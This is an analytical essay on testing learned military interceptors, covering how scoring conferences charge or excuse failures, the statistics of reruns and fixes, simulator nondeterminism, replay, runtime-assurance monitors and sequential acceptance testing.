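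The next question is whether the malfunction was harmless, meaning that it endangered nobody, left performance above the acceptable level and did not stop the cannon from firing in any mode. Finally, a malfunction is excused if the crew could fix it within five minutes with the tools and parts they carry. A malfunction can be charged only if it is not excused at any of these steps.

Members also decide how severe a failure was. *MIL-S-62469(AT)*, a specification for trailers in the Patriot air defense system, divides chargeable failures into mission-essential and non-mission-essential ones. The Army procedure uses three nested classes. An operational mission failure is also an essential maintenance action, because someone has to repair the equipment before it can return to its mission, and every essential maintenance action is also an unscheduled maintenance action.

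Finally, the conference decides chargeability by assigning the incident a primary cause. Possible causes include the contractor's hardware or software, the crew, the maintenance staff, the manuals, the training, and government-supplied equipment. In developmental testing, evaluators normally count only incidents charged to hardware or software against the reliability requirement and report the others for information.

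### The Navy's scoring board

The Navy gives this work to its own test organization, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR). Under OPTEVFOR's *Test Reporting Handbook* (2021), the chair of the scoring board is a section head from the division that ran the test, or a branch or department head from the squadron that ran it. The test director, the analysts and representatives of the headquarters staff must attend. The program office is invited, as is DOT&E for programs it oversees, and support contractors may come.

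The board inventories the data, qualifies them, and then scores the runs. Qualifying a run means checking that typical sailors operated the system against realistic threats, that the system was in the right configuration, and that conditions such as range or speed stayed within the test plan's tolerances. The members also check whether each data point was a valid opportunity for the system to do its job. If they exclude any data, they have to record the reason, discuss it at a later working group, and brief a deputy director.

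Members don't have to agree. The Navy warns them against "Groupthink", and when the test team and the headquarters staff cannot settle a dispute, the chair records both views for two senior officials to resolve later. By contrast, *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria*, an appendix to another military specification, relies on the conference's consensus when members drop a failure because of a repair. Recording the disagreement suits an unexplained miss better, because discussion won't reveal the cause and a forced consensus would hide that it is unknown.

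A test organization that judges whether its own trials were valid may be slow to admit that it ran one badly. The program office is invited to the scoring conference and is the obvious party to point out the problem, but the chair can decide without its agreement.

### What an Army analyst remembered

James Streilein joined the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity as a reliability analyst in 1974 and later became executive director of the Army's test command. He told Barton (2023), in *Interview with Dr. James J. Streilein*, that contractors and program managers blamed every reliability failure on the testers or on soldiers who had abused the equipment or made mistakes with it. If the other conference members did not accept that, the contractor argued that the Army's requirements documents had not described the environment where the system would have to work. At one review, a contractor's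 engineer told Streilein that all the failures would be fixed, and that Streilein would be sued if he kept reporting reliability below the requirement.

This is one evaluator's memory, decades later, of people who opposed him. Some of the contractors were presumably right, since soldiers do abuse equipment and the scoring rules excuse failures that result from it. His account is useful mainly because it shows the order of the defenses. Each defense is easier to make for a learned system. A laboratory can examine a snapped bracket to find out whether a soldier overloaded it, but when a classifier misses a drone, there may be no physical evidence to refute the developer.

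### One missed target, question by question

In a hypothetical test, a crew launches an interceptor against a target drone flying at a height of 50 meters, and the interceptor flies its search pattern without reporting a target. The crew launches the same interceptor five more times within the hour, against the same target at the same height. Each time it locks on and closes in, breaking off just short of contact to save drones. The scoring conference now has to classify one failure in six runs.

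*System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria* defines a "no test", or invalid trial, as an incident unrelated to hardware performance, typically caused by preparations, test site limits, abuse, accidents, improper operation or unrealistic conditions. The log shows none of these causes. The developer points out that the sun was low and may have put glare on the lens. This is plausible but impossible to check without the pictures, and the next run succeeded in the same sunlight. Read literally, the definition would also make every error by a learned model a "no test", because those errors don't involve hardware.

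The Navy's tolerances would help a little. If the plan allowed any sun angle above ten degrees and the sun was at twelve degrees, the run is valid. But tolerances cover only the conditions someone thought to write down, and the difference that mattered may have been a few pixels of branch behind the target.

The user's representative says the system failed because it ignored a valid target. But the same appendix defines a system failure as a malfunction that required corrective action which nobody could have deferred, and nobody corrected anything. The developer adds that the requirement was to engage 80% of targets, and five in six is 83%. *DAPS Subsection 5 2 Suitability* (2008), a draft defense department guide for program reviews, explains why both sides can be right. Testers can measure a deterministic requirement such as weight again and get the same answer, but they can only infer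 reliability from a sample. The conference should score the trial, which failed whatever the system's average may be.

Scoring the failure's severity raises a different problem. In combat, the hostile drone would have got through, which makes this an operational mission failure. Under the Army's nested classes, an operational mission failure implies a repair, yet the interceptor was ready for its mission again without anyone touching it. The cannon rules would also allow the developer to argue that the crew overcame the trouble in under five minutes by launching again. Five minutes is a sensible allowance for a cannon with a jammed breech, but an interceptor's target is gone by then.

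The conference has the most trouble deciding what to charge the failure to. Technicians find no loose connector or worn motor. Programmers find no faulty line of code, because the software did its arithmetic correctly. The crew followed the test card and the target flew as planned, so each representative can show that his part worked. The categories in older criteria don't help because they assume the cause is known. The Patriot trailer specification, for example, lists failures from poor workmanship.

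Software is the better charge for the miss, because the contractor delivered the model as part of the software and its output was wrong. A conference that wants to close the file will be strongly tempted to charge the crew or government equipment instead, which would remove the miss from the reliability score in a developmental test. The developer will ask which defect he should repair. There may be none that he can repair separately, but the conference should not drop the charge for that reason.

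Five clean reruns are weak evidence that the failure will not recur. A system that fails to engage one target in ten would still produce five clean runs in a row 59% of the time. With one failure in six runs, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.4% to 64%, so the reruns show little more than that the interceptor does not always miss under this condition.

### How "no test" rulings raise the score

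An event of 20 trials with 6 failures has a success rate of 70%. If the conference rules 3 of the failures "no test", the score becomes 14 successes in 17 trials, or 82%. A weapon with a pass threshold of 80% now passes on the same flights.

Each of the three rulings may be reasonable on its own. The bias arises because the members look for irregularities only after a failure. Suppose they excluded the three misses because the sun was low, but the sun was equally low in 7 of the 14 successes. If they applied the ruling to all 20 trials, 10 would remain, with 7 successes, and the score would be 70% again.

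For a weapon with true success rate *p*, and a conference that finds grounds to exclude a share *q* of the failures but never examines a success, the score tends toward

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

A weapon with a true success rate of 70% scores 77% if the conference excuses three of every ten failures, and 82% if it excuses half. Flying more trials does not correct the error, because the score converges on the inflated figure.

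Flying the excluded trial again produces the same bias. In a test that requires at least 8 hits in 10 launches, a weapon that hits 70% of the time passes 38% of the time. If the conference always excuses one failure and has that launch repeated, the weapon's chance of passing rises to 57%.

A ruling is sound if the conference members could have made it without knowing the result. The Missile Defense Agency's exclusion of its May 2007 test comes close to that standard, because the target broke down before the crew had fired anything. Excluding a flight for low sun does not meet it unless the test plan had set a limit on sun angle. Exclusions decided after the result is known are a bigger problem for learned systems than they were for missiles, because learned systems are sensitive to so many small differences that a motivated engineer can find something unusual about almost any flight.

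### Checking that a fix worked

Conferences also remove failures from the count when they believe that the developer has fixed them. *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria* allows this if the members agree that a modification was satisfactory and would have prevented the failure or made it substantially rarer. If a bracket snaps after 500 miles, running a stronger one for a few thousand miles without a failure is convincing evidence that the fix worked. A fix for an intermittent failure is much harder to confirm, because the failure often would not have recurred even without the fix.

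Suppose the interceptor ignores 10% of valid targets. The developer retrains the classifier, and it engages the target in ten reruns out of ten. Even if the retraining achieved nothing, ten clean reruns would happen 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The testers need 29 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%, the same number they would need to demonstrate a 90% success rate with no earlier test data.

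| Failure rate before the fix | Chance of ten clean reruns if nothing changed | Clean reruns needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The conference does not know which row applies, because one failure in six runs is compatible with all of them. The reruns also have to be done under the condition that produced the failure. Even then, successful reruns cannot easily show whether the retraining eliminated the failure or only made it less frequent. If the retraining only halved the failure rate, from 10% to 5%, 29 clean reruns would still happen 23% of the time.

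How strongly ten clean reruns support a fix depends on how often such fixes work. If half of them succeed completely and the rest do nothing, a fix that passes ten reruns has a 74% chance of being genuine. If only a quarter succeed, the chance is 49%. Streilein told Barton that contractors and program managers commonly claimed to understand every failure and promised an improvement before the next test or fielding, and that this often turned out to be untrue. He gave no figures, but his experience is a reason not to assume a high success rate.

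The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) suggests that the defense department should not move a system into operational testing on the basis of paper studies of planned improvements alone. The Navy tests repairs separately. OPTEVFOR requires a plan that states which data the testers will collect and how the data will show whether the developer has corrected the deficiency. The test report then rates the deficiency as corrected, substantially mitigated or not corrected. For programs under DOT&E oversight, such a test can change a satisfactory finding on a major operational question to unsatisfactory, but a series of clean runs cannot change an unsatisfactory finding to satisfactory.

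That is a severe rule, and a developer who has cured the fault has to wait for a larger test to prove it. It may be too severe for a physical part that failed from a known cause, but it seems about right for a retrained model, because the new parameters can also change how the weapon behaves where it used to succeed.

### Faults that mechanics could not duplicate

Aircraft mechanics faced a similar problem long before learned systems existed. A pilot reports that the radar dropped out in flight, the ground crew runs its checks, and the radar works. The US Air Force calls this "cannot duplicate". If the crew removes the unit anyway and the repair shop finds nothing wrong, the shop records "retest OK", which civil airlines call "no fault found". Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, commonly from about a fifth to about half of the aircraft electronics units that crews remove. The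 figures are hard to compare because some cover only what the shop finds, while others also include complaints that never led to a removal.

Some of these units are healthy, and the mechanic removed the wrong box. Others have a cracked solder joint that opens only in the cold or under vibration and closes on a warm, still bench. The services learned to shake, heat and cool a suspect unit during the test, and to use equipment that monitors many connections at once for breaks lasting a fraction of a second. They also tracked units by serial number and took "bad actors", boxes that kept coming back with no fault found, out of circulation.

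All of this depends on crews reporting problems they cannot prove. Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) quotes a defence requirement that contractors report suspected failures as well as observed ones.

Testers of learned systems can also keep unproven failures on file, and they can do the equivalent of shaking and heating hardware by flying the target again in slightly different light or positions. Tracking by serial number will not help them. A cracked joint belongs to one radar, but every interceptor of the same build carries the same parameters, so one that ignored a target is no more suspect than the others. The conditions of the failure may recur, though. Three ranges might each report one unexplained miss, and each conference might reasonably dismiss its own. Only someone who saw all three reports together would notice that every miss happened in front of trees.

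The age of a fault also matters less in a frozen model, which keeps missing at the same low rate throughout its service, whereas a cracked joint usually gets worse until somebody finds it.

### Rules that would work without a cause

Some possible rules for such failures already partly exist. The Navy's tolerances are one way to decide in advance what makes a trial invalid, and IDA recommends defining failures and scoring criteria early and keeping them consistent across all phases so that analysts can combine the data. A program could go further and have one officer judge a trial's validity from the instrument records before learning the result, much as committees in medical trials classify patients' outcomes without knowing who received the drug.

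No list of grounds for excluding a trial will be complete. *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria* states that hard rules cannot cover every incident and that members must use judgment. If a truck drove through the interceptor's path, for example, nobody would want to count that trial just because the plan had not mentioned trucks. Members could still add a new ground for exclusion, provided that they also apply it to the hits.

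Another rule would count a failure that nobody can reproduce or explain, unless there is positive evidence that the range caused it. The British requirement to report suspected failures is a smaller step in the same direction. Developers can fairly object that this rule would penalize them for other people's mistakes. If hidden faults in the range equipment spoiled one trial in twenty, a weapon that succeeds 95% of the time would score about 90%, and could miss its requirement because of those faults. But excusing every failure that nobody can explain would favor the systems whose failures are hardest to understand.

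If a scoring conference charged the failure to a model version and a condition, it would not need to find a broken part. The entry for the interceptor would read "build 12, target at 50 meters in front of trees, low sun", with no cause given. The US Army Developmental Test Command already advises marking on its charts when testers installed a modification, so that readers can separate the failures before it from those after. The drawback is thin data, since twenty trials spread over two builds and four conditions leave only two or three for each combination. Developers could also abuse the rule by retraining after every bad result and declaring the old failures obsolete. A program can discourage this by setting aside the old build's successes along with its failures.

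The conference could also report success rates before and after its rulings instead of a single verdict. In the example above, these would be 14 of 20 and 14 of 17, with a reason for each of the three exclusions. Officials deciding whether to buy a weapon may find two numbers unhelpful, and a program's supporters will quote the higher one, but printing both at least shows readers that the purchase depends on three rulings.

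An unexplained failure also needs to stay on record after the conference ends. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, lists a system for reporting and analyzing failures as one element of a reliability program, maintained from design through the weapon's years in service. If the interceptor's one miss stays open in such a system, and soldiers later report that the interceptor does not respond to targets near woods, an analyst can connect the two. Those reports may not arrive, because a crew whose interceptor never detects its target has nothing to report unless someone saw the drone.

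## Replaying a run and limiting its variation

A miss that stays on file after a scoring conference is most useful if engineers can replay it. They can do so only if someone recorded enough of the flight, and even a perfect recording cannot show what would have happened if the interceptor had turned the other way. Replay also does not make the next flight more predictable. To do that, engineers have to limit what the learned part of the weapon can do.

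### What to record

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, software build, processor type | Other weights or another processor can give the same picture a different score |
| Seeds of all random-number generators | Without them, a planner that draws random paths draws new ones |
| Raw sensor data | The exact input never comes back |
| Arrival time of each message, and the order in which programs handled them | A detection that arrives 2 milliseconds late leaves the planner with an older position |
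| Operator inputs and their times | The crew's corrections changed the flight |
| Internal state at the start, such as existing tracks or earlier text | The same picture can lead to a different action |

Sensor data take up the most space. A 640 by 480 color camera at 30 frames per second produces about 28 megabytes per second, or 3.3 gigabytes in a two-minute flight. A memory card can hold that much, but an interceptor that rams its target may destroy the card, and a small drone's radio link usually can't carry that much data. Compressing the images is risky. Cidon and colleagues found that compression alone can change a classifier's output.

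Message order is harder to recover when several vehicles cooperate. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* notes that common messaging software does not guarantee that messages arrive in the order they were sent, and that a central log may lose the exact order of events. Distant observers cannot see a vehicle's internal status or confidence scores. The paper recommends stamping each vehicle's record with both local and shared time. If two drones' clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, a log stamped only with local time may reverse the order of two messages sent 4 milliseconds apart.

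Recording also uses processor time, which can alter message arrival times. Testers should therefore leave the recorder running in the fielded build, or check that switching it off does not change the results.

### Open-loop replay

In an open-loop replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the model and compare its outputs with the log. The outputs do not affect later frames, which were already recorded. Engineers can use the replay to check whether the computation repeats and to experiment on a single failure. For example, they might paint out a branch behind the target in the frames where an interceptor lost its lock, then rerun those frames. If the lock now holds, the branch probably contributed to the miss.

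The method stops working once a new output would have changed what the camera saw next. In an invented example, a new build turns half a second earlier than the old one, accelerating sideways at 10 meters per second squared. By the time the old build starts to turn, the new one would be 1.25 meters off the recorded path. With the target 100 meters away and 16 pixels per degree, the target would appear about 11 pixels from where the recording shows it, more than twice its own width. From then on, the recorded frames would not match what the new build's camera would have seen.

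Open-loop replay can also make a bad build look good. If the new build responds too weakly when the target drifts toward the edge of the picture, engineers may miss it because the old build corrected such drift promptly, leaving few of those frames to replay. Conversely, replay can count a harmless change, such as passing a tree on the other side, as an error.

### Closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the vehicle according to the model's commands and generates the next image from the new position. This can show whether a missed detection affected the outcome, since the interceptor may find the target again two frames later. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) cites earlier work in which closed-loop simulation revealed failures that tests of the network alone did not.

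The disadvantage of simulation is that the pictures are synthetic, so a sensible procedure uses both simulation and replay. Engineers first replay the camera data to find the frame where the output went wrong. They then start the simulator from the vehicle's recorded state at that moment and change one thing at a time. This isolates the effect of a change only if the simulator gives the same result when nothing changes, and many simulators do not.

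### Simulators that do not repeat

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. The researchers gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes at a T-junction, ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times, and calculated the standard deviation of every actor's position at each moment. The largest was 59 cm, in a scenario where a car hit a pedestrian. In the two scenarios with cars but no collision, the largest values were 3 and 7 cm. When only pedestrians were present, the standard deviation was less than a trillionth of a meter.

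The two main causes of variation between runs were collisions and heavy computer load. Game engines are built to prioritize smooth play, and a heavily loaded processor may carry out tasks in a different order on each run. Chance and colleagues used a fixed time step throughout and loaded the computer artificially to measure the effect. When they excluded runs above 75% load and everything after a collision, the worst deviation fell to 0.98 cm, just under the 1 cm limit they had set. In a preliminary study, the engine's own settings for more deterministic behavior had made no significant difference.

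A driving test loses little by stopping at the collision, because the car has already failed, but an interceptor's purpose is to collide. Chance and colleagues also saw a second car, not involved in the crash, begin to vary widely from run to run about five seconds later. In a simulated raid by several drones, everything after the first hit might therefore be outside the repeatable part of the run.

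Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and three differed by more than about 10 cm. A tester who ran the same trial only 100 times would have a 74% chance of missing all such deviations. The researchers therefore judged the simulator by its largest deviation instead of its average.

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports running a driving system with frozen weights through 128 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, ten times each. In 40 of them, the number of safety violations changed from run to run. One scenario, in which the car met another vehicle at a junction, had four different outcomes. The car crossed safely, hit the other vehicle, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then caused several collisions while trying to drive on. The researchers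 suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions led to different decisions. They attribute the variation to the simulator because they could control the driving system's randomness, but rounding or timing differences inside the driving system could still have contributed. An open-loop replay of saved sensor data would check for those.

The least consistent scenario varied for a different reason. A software bug let the car drive through a street barrier on every run, and CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions even though the driving looked the same each time.

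Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. Every repeat matched, including the path of each vehicle, once they fixed a fault by explicitly resetting the environment before each scenario. MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists, and its driving agent used simulated range sensors instead of camera images, so the result does not show that a simulator realistic enough to test a camera-guided weapon can be as repeatable. For any simulator, they recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run.

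The size of the problem varies greatly between set-ups. Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of simulator and driving system, running each scenario ten times. The share of scenarios that passed on some runs and failed on others was about 1% for lane keeping on an empty road, and 74% for keeping a distance from other vehicles in the BeamNG simulator. Simulated drones also behave inconsistently. According to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of obstacle avoidance, a drone may take different paths around the same obstacles, and borderline scenarios pass in some runs and fail in others.

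### Why testers should keep the unstable runs

Some researchers discard such scenarios. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests, depending on the definition of failure, changed their result and were excluded from its data. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a less drastic approach, in which researchers run a scenario in two simulators and put more trust in results that agree.

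Both approaches risk discarding informative failures, as a scoring conference does when it rules awkward failures "no test". Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 unstable scenarios to check whether the odd runs were simply broken. The simulator broke the laws of physics in only one, when the streets disappeared from under the car. Eleven showed erratic control, such as a car turning in circles, and in the other 28 every run looked like normal driving. Most of the instability therefore came from close calls, which a tester should want to see.

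Repeating these scenarios also reveals more failures. With Pylot, a driving system made of several modules, a search that ran each scenario once found 19 scenarios in which the car failed to keep clear of other vehicles, and running each scenario ten times raised the total to 66. The comparison suggests that a scenario in the larger group failed on roughly three runs in ten, so a single run would usually have missed the failure.

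### Recent simulators, including military ones

Simulators that run on graphics processors have their own sources of variation. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) used Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of robots at once, and explains that a fixed seed does not guarantee a deterministic run. Changing simulation parameters during a run can alter the order in which the processor does arithmetic, and the resulting rounding differences grow over many frames. The researchers accepted this because they needed the speed.

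*BVR Sim* (2026) describes a research simulator for air combat beyond visual range and warns that the two versions of its underlying software may produce different flight paths. The paper ran each learning method only once and states that the results do not support a ranking of the methods. The simulator's modeling of jamming, weather and detailed countermeasures is incomplete, so it is suitable for research but not for deciding whether to accept a weapon.

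*NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training software to defend computer networks, produces bit-for-bit identical output when run with the same seed. It starts a new seeded generator for every episode, resets each component from the seed, and takes log times from a simulated clock. Automatic tests compare digital fingerprints of the whole output and check that two simulations running side by side do not affect each other. Repeatability is easier for a network simulator because it doesn't have to model flight or generate camera images, but a flight simulator could use the same fingerprint check.

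### One seed is one draw

A fixed seed helps an engineer find a fault. If a simulated interceptor crashes on seed 4,117, the engineer can run that seed again, stop just before the crash and examine every variable. Without repeatability, even simple debugging steps become unreliable. Delta debugging, for example, removes parts of a failing scenario until only those needed for the failure remain. If the failure occurs on half of the runs, one clean run after removing a parked truck does not show that the truck mattered.

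*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes deliberate randomness, which a seed controls, from variation in the infrastructure that runs the test. To reproduce infrastructure variation, engineers must control the order of execution. Chance and colleagues point to rr, a debugger Mozilla developed to catch tests that fail only occasionally. It runs all processes on one processor core, so they cannot interfere with one another in a different order each time. A vehicle whose programs must run in parallel could not work that way in flight.

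Repeated runs with one fixed seed cannot be used to estimate a success rate. In a deterministic simulator, a hundred such runs give the same result every time, so they count as only one trial. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training drones in the Gazebo robot simulator, five training runs of a hovering task with one seed produced coinciding learning curves, while five runs with different seeds spread widely. The first five runs alone would have given the false impression that training always went that way.

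A developer can also choose a seed because it gives a good result. An interceptor that hits on 30% of simulated flights has a 97% chance of hitting on at least one of ten seeds, and the developer can then replay that flight at every demonstration. The same thing happens unintentionally when an engineer keeps adjusting the software until it succeeds on the demonstration seed.

Rerunning a failing seed can make a fix appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose an interceptor fails on 10% of seeds, and an engineer makes an irrelevant change that uses one extra random number. All later draws shift, so the failing seed now effectively produces a new flight, which has a 90% chance of succeeding. Success on that seed is therefore poor evidence of a repair unless the interceptor also succeeds on fresh seeds. Giving the wind, the sensor noise and the planner separate random number generators reduces the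 problem, because an extra draw in the planner then doesn't change the wind.

Testers can keep the advantages of seeds by using each one to identify a run. *Stochastic High Fidelity Simulation and Scenarios for Testing* (2021) describes a simulation of fixed-wing aircraft navigating without satellite signals, which stores a seed for each flight and runs 100 flights by default. An analyst can estimate performance from all the flights and then repeat any one of them exactly. For an acceptance test, someone other than the developer should draw the seeds after the build is frozen, and the report should list every seed.

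### A monitor and a simpler controller

Engineers can also limit variation while the weapon is in use. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing artificial intelligence describes runtime assurance, which pairs a learned model that performs well on average but can fail badly with a less capable but more dependable alternative. A monitor checks in real time whether the learned model is dependable for the current input and switches to the alternative when it is not.

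The guidebook suggests that the monitor check whether the system's present state was rare or absent in training, whether the input or the output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a very small change in the input would change the output. For the last check, a monitor could shift each frame by a pixel or two in several directions, run the model on every copy, and switch if the outputs disagree. Five copies would need about five times the computing power, which a small drone may not have.

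Physical limits are easier to monitor than recognition. Suppose an interceptor flies at 40 meters per second toward the edge of a range and can brake at 10 meters per second squared (all figures here are invented). It needs

*v*² / (2*a*) = 40² / (2 × 10) = 80 meters

to stop. If the monitor and the switch together take up to 0.2 seconds, the interceptor covers another 8 meters, and an uncertainty of 2 meters in its position brings the total to 90. A monitor that hands over to a simple braking controller at 90 meters should keep the interceptor inside the range whatever the learned model does. The calculation uses only speed, braking and delay, which engineers can measure, and performance changes smoothly with all three. The assumptions that let a few trials count for a conventional weapon therefore apply again to this one claim.

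### The extra tests

A monitored weapon is a more complicated system than the learned model alone. The guidebook lists further things to verify:

- The monitor reliably notices, in real time, when the model is not dependable.
- Switching to the alternative and back is timely and works.
- The alternative does the job adequately when it takes over.
- The parts do not interact in harmful ways.
- If the alternative is a person, fatigue, attention and response time do not defeat it.
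- Everything works within the available power and cooling.

Some of these fallbacks are easy to test. Testers can force the learned model to issue a bad command, then check whether the switch works and the braking controller stops the interceptor. Because they don't have to wait for a natural failure, they could fit 29 forced failures into an afternoon of flights. Handing control to a person would fail in the last seconds of an intercept, because the interceptor would travel another 80 meters if the operator took two seconds to react.

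It is much harder to establish whether the monitor detects natural failures. Engineers can run it on the recorded frames of past misses, but there may be few of those. A monitor that uses the same images as the model can also miss the same target the model missed.

Mission success depends on the false alarms as well. If the model alone fails on a share *q* of flights, the monitor catches a share *c* of those failures, it also interrupts a share *f* of the flights that would have succeeded, and the alternative completes a share *b* of the flights it takes over, the success rate is

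(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *b*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

Suppose a model fails on 20% of flights, and a monitor catches 70% of the failures but also interrupts 10% of the successes. If the monitor hands those flights to an alternative that completes half of them, the success rate rises from 80% to 83%. If the alternative can only break off the attack, the rate falls to 72%. Uncaught failures drop from 20% to 6% of flights in both cases. Breaking off may still be the right choice, even though a hostile drone gets through each time an interceptor does so unnecessarily. According to the guidebook, the defense department's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete an engagement in the time the commander intends, obtain further orders or end the engagement.

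Variation in a simulator affects its estimates of these benefits. *AEGIS* (2026) tested a backup for robot-control models on 700 combinations of task and seed, 212 of which had been run on more than one computer. The simulator did not give identical results across computers, so some of the 212 could count as a success or a failure depending on the run chosen. When the researchers redrew that choice 2,000 times, one measured advantage of the backup fell from 5.4 percentage points to a median of 2.5, though it never reversed.

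### Which claims become repeatable

| Claim about the monitored interceptor | What it depends on | Do repeats agree? |
|---|---|---|
| It stops before the edge of the range | Position sensor, braking, simple controller | Nearly always, within the tested speeds and winds |
| It brakes once the monitor has triggered | Switch and simple controller | Nearly always |
| The monitor triggers on a given approach | How close the reading is to the monitor's threshold | Often not, when the reading is close |
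| It recognizes a drone in front of trees | Learned model | Only as often as its success rate allows |
| It hits the target | Everything above, and the target | Only as often as its success rate allows |

The monitor's threshold adds another point where small differences matter. Of two flights that approach the range boundary almost identically, one may trigger the monitor at 90 meters and the other may turn away at 91. Both stay inside the range, so the safety claim holds each time even though the flight paths differ. If the monitor could return control immediately, an interceptor near the threshold might switch between controllers several times a second. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring a clear margin before the switch back, or by leaving the simple controller in control for the rest of the flight.

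The repeatable claims also depend on accurate inputs. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the monitor may no longer have a reliable position to compare with the boundary. Maps of friendly troops go out of date as the troops move. Testers should therefore repeat the forced failures under jamming and with outdated troop positions before they extend the claims to combat.

Runtime assurance is least useful where a learned model does something no simpler method can. A braking controller can replace a learned one near a boundary, but there may be no dependable substitute for a learned model that recognizes a small drone against branches. Developers of software agents face the same limit when they constrain an agent's steps to make its runs match. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports repeatability and correctness separately because a run can be deterministic and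 wrong. A monitored interceptor that breaks off every attack on a drone in front of trees would be highly repeatable, but it would not stop those drones.

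## Measuring a success rate instead of a single result

Even with limits and a monitor, an interceptor's success against drones in front of trees will vary from flight to flight. Testers who accept this write the requirement as a success rate under stated conditions. They explore that rate with many inexpensive simulated runs, check the simulation against fewer live launches, and report how much the results vary.

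### Writing a requirement that a test can answer

A usable requirement specifies the success rate, the mix of conditions it applies to, and the risk of error the buyer will accept. A requirement that says only "The interceptor shall destroy a small drone" could be judged on a single launch. For example, a buyer might want an interceptor that hits 90% of the time and consider 70% unacceptable. The buyer might then accept a 10% chance of rejecting a 90% weapon and a 10% chance of accepting a 70% one.

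The success rate depends on the mix of test conditions. An interceptor that hits 95% of targets against clear sky and 60% of targets in front of trees has an overall rate of 88% if one target in five has trees behind it, and 78% if half of them do. A developer and a tester who assume different mixes can therefore disagree by about ten points even if both calculate correctly.

The Department of Defense guidebook on testing artificial intelligence warns against comparative requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", which don't specify whether the comparison is with the best person or the average one, or with peak or typical performance. Testers have traditionally checked that a requirement is testable in principle, and the guidebook says that for learned systems they should also check that the program can afford the test. Demonstrating a 99% success rate at 95% confidence, for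 example, takes 299 launches without a miss, so a program should work out how many launches it needs before it signs a contract.

### Cheap runs before expensive ones

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends starting with large batches of inexpensive tests on a single component, such as the target detector and its camera. These tests show the conditions in which the component nearly always works, nearly always fails, or has an uncertain outcome. Testers then use the more expensive, accurate tests on the uncertain conditions, because they learn little from a trial whose result they already know. They add components and repeat the process until they are flying the whole weapon.

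A Defense Science Board study, quoted in the Department of Defense guidebook on artificial intelligence, similarly proposed simulating thousands of cases and comparing the results statistically with the required standard. Testers would then fly real tests to see whether the simulation matches reality in unusual cases.

According to the same guidebook, the most faithful simulation runs the weapon's actual software in real time, preferably on the intended processor. At two minutes a flight, 10,000 simulated flights would occupy one test bench day and night for about two weeks.

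Choosing doubtful conditions for the live launches also changes what the live score means. Suppose the simulator predicts the rates above, 95% against sky and 60% in front of trees, and the requirement assumes one target in five has trees behind it. The predicted field rate is then 88%. If the crew flies five launches in each condition, the simulator predicts an average of 7.75 hits in ten. Eight hits would agree well with that prediction, even though the live score of 80% is eight points below the predicted field rate. Testers should therefore compare each live result with the prediction for its own condition, then weight the conditions to match the requirement.

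When live and simulated results conflict, the autonomous-systems guidebook says the cause is usually the simulator's assumptions, and it advises repairing the model and rerunning the large batches. It recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as their average. The spread matters for a learned system because a simulator can get the average right while producing flights that are too similar to one another.

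### Stopping when the answer is clear

The number of live launches need not be fixed in advance. The same guidebook recommends sequential testing, in which each result helps decide what to do next. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on American weapons problems during the Second World War, devised the standard version for pass/fail trials. After each launch, testers calculate how much better a 90% success rate explains the record than a 70% rate does:

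ratio = (0.9 / 0.7)ˢ × (0.1 / 0.3)ᶠ,

where *s* is the number of successes and *f* the number of failures. Each hit multiplies the ratio by about 1.29, and each miss divides it by 3. With both error risks set at 10%, Wald's rule accepts the weapon when the ratio reaches 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/9. Nine straight hits give a ratio of 9.6, so the weapon passes. Two straight misses give exactly 1/9, so it fails. After a mixed record, testing continues until the ratio reaches one of the limits.

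| Failures so far | Accept when successes reach | Reject if successes are no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | (cannot reject yet) |
| 1 | 14 | (cannot reject yet) |
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 4 |
| 4 | 27 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 13 |

Under this rule, a weapon with a 90% success rate fails the test about 7% of the time, and one with a 70% success rate passes about 9% of the time. The test takes 17 launches on average for the better weapon and 14 for the worse one. A fixed-length test with the same limits on both risks needs 25 launches and allows four failures.

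The saving in launches is only an average. About one event in eight would still be undecided after 25 launches, and a weapon with a true success rate of 80% would take about 21 on average and pass a little less than half the time. A range has to book its days in advance, so the plan needs a maximum number of launches and a rule for deciding the result if the test reaches it. Testers must write down both before the first launch, because otherwise the program could keep extending the test until the score was good enough.

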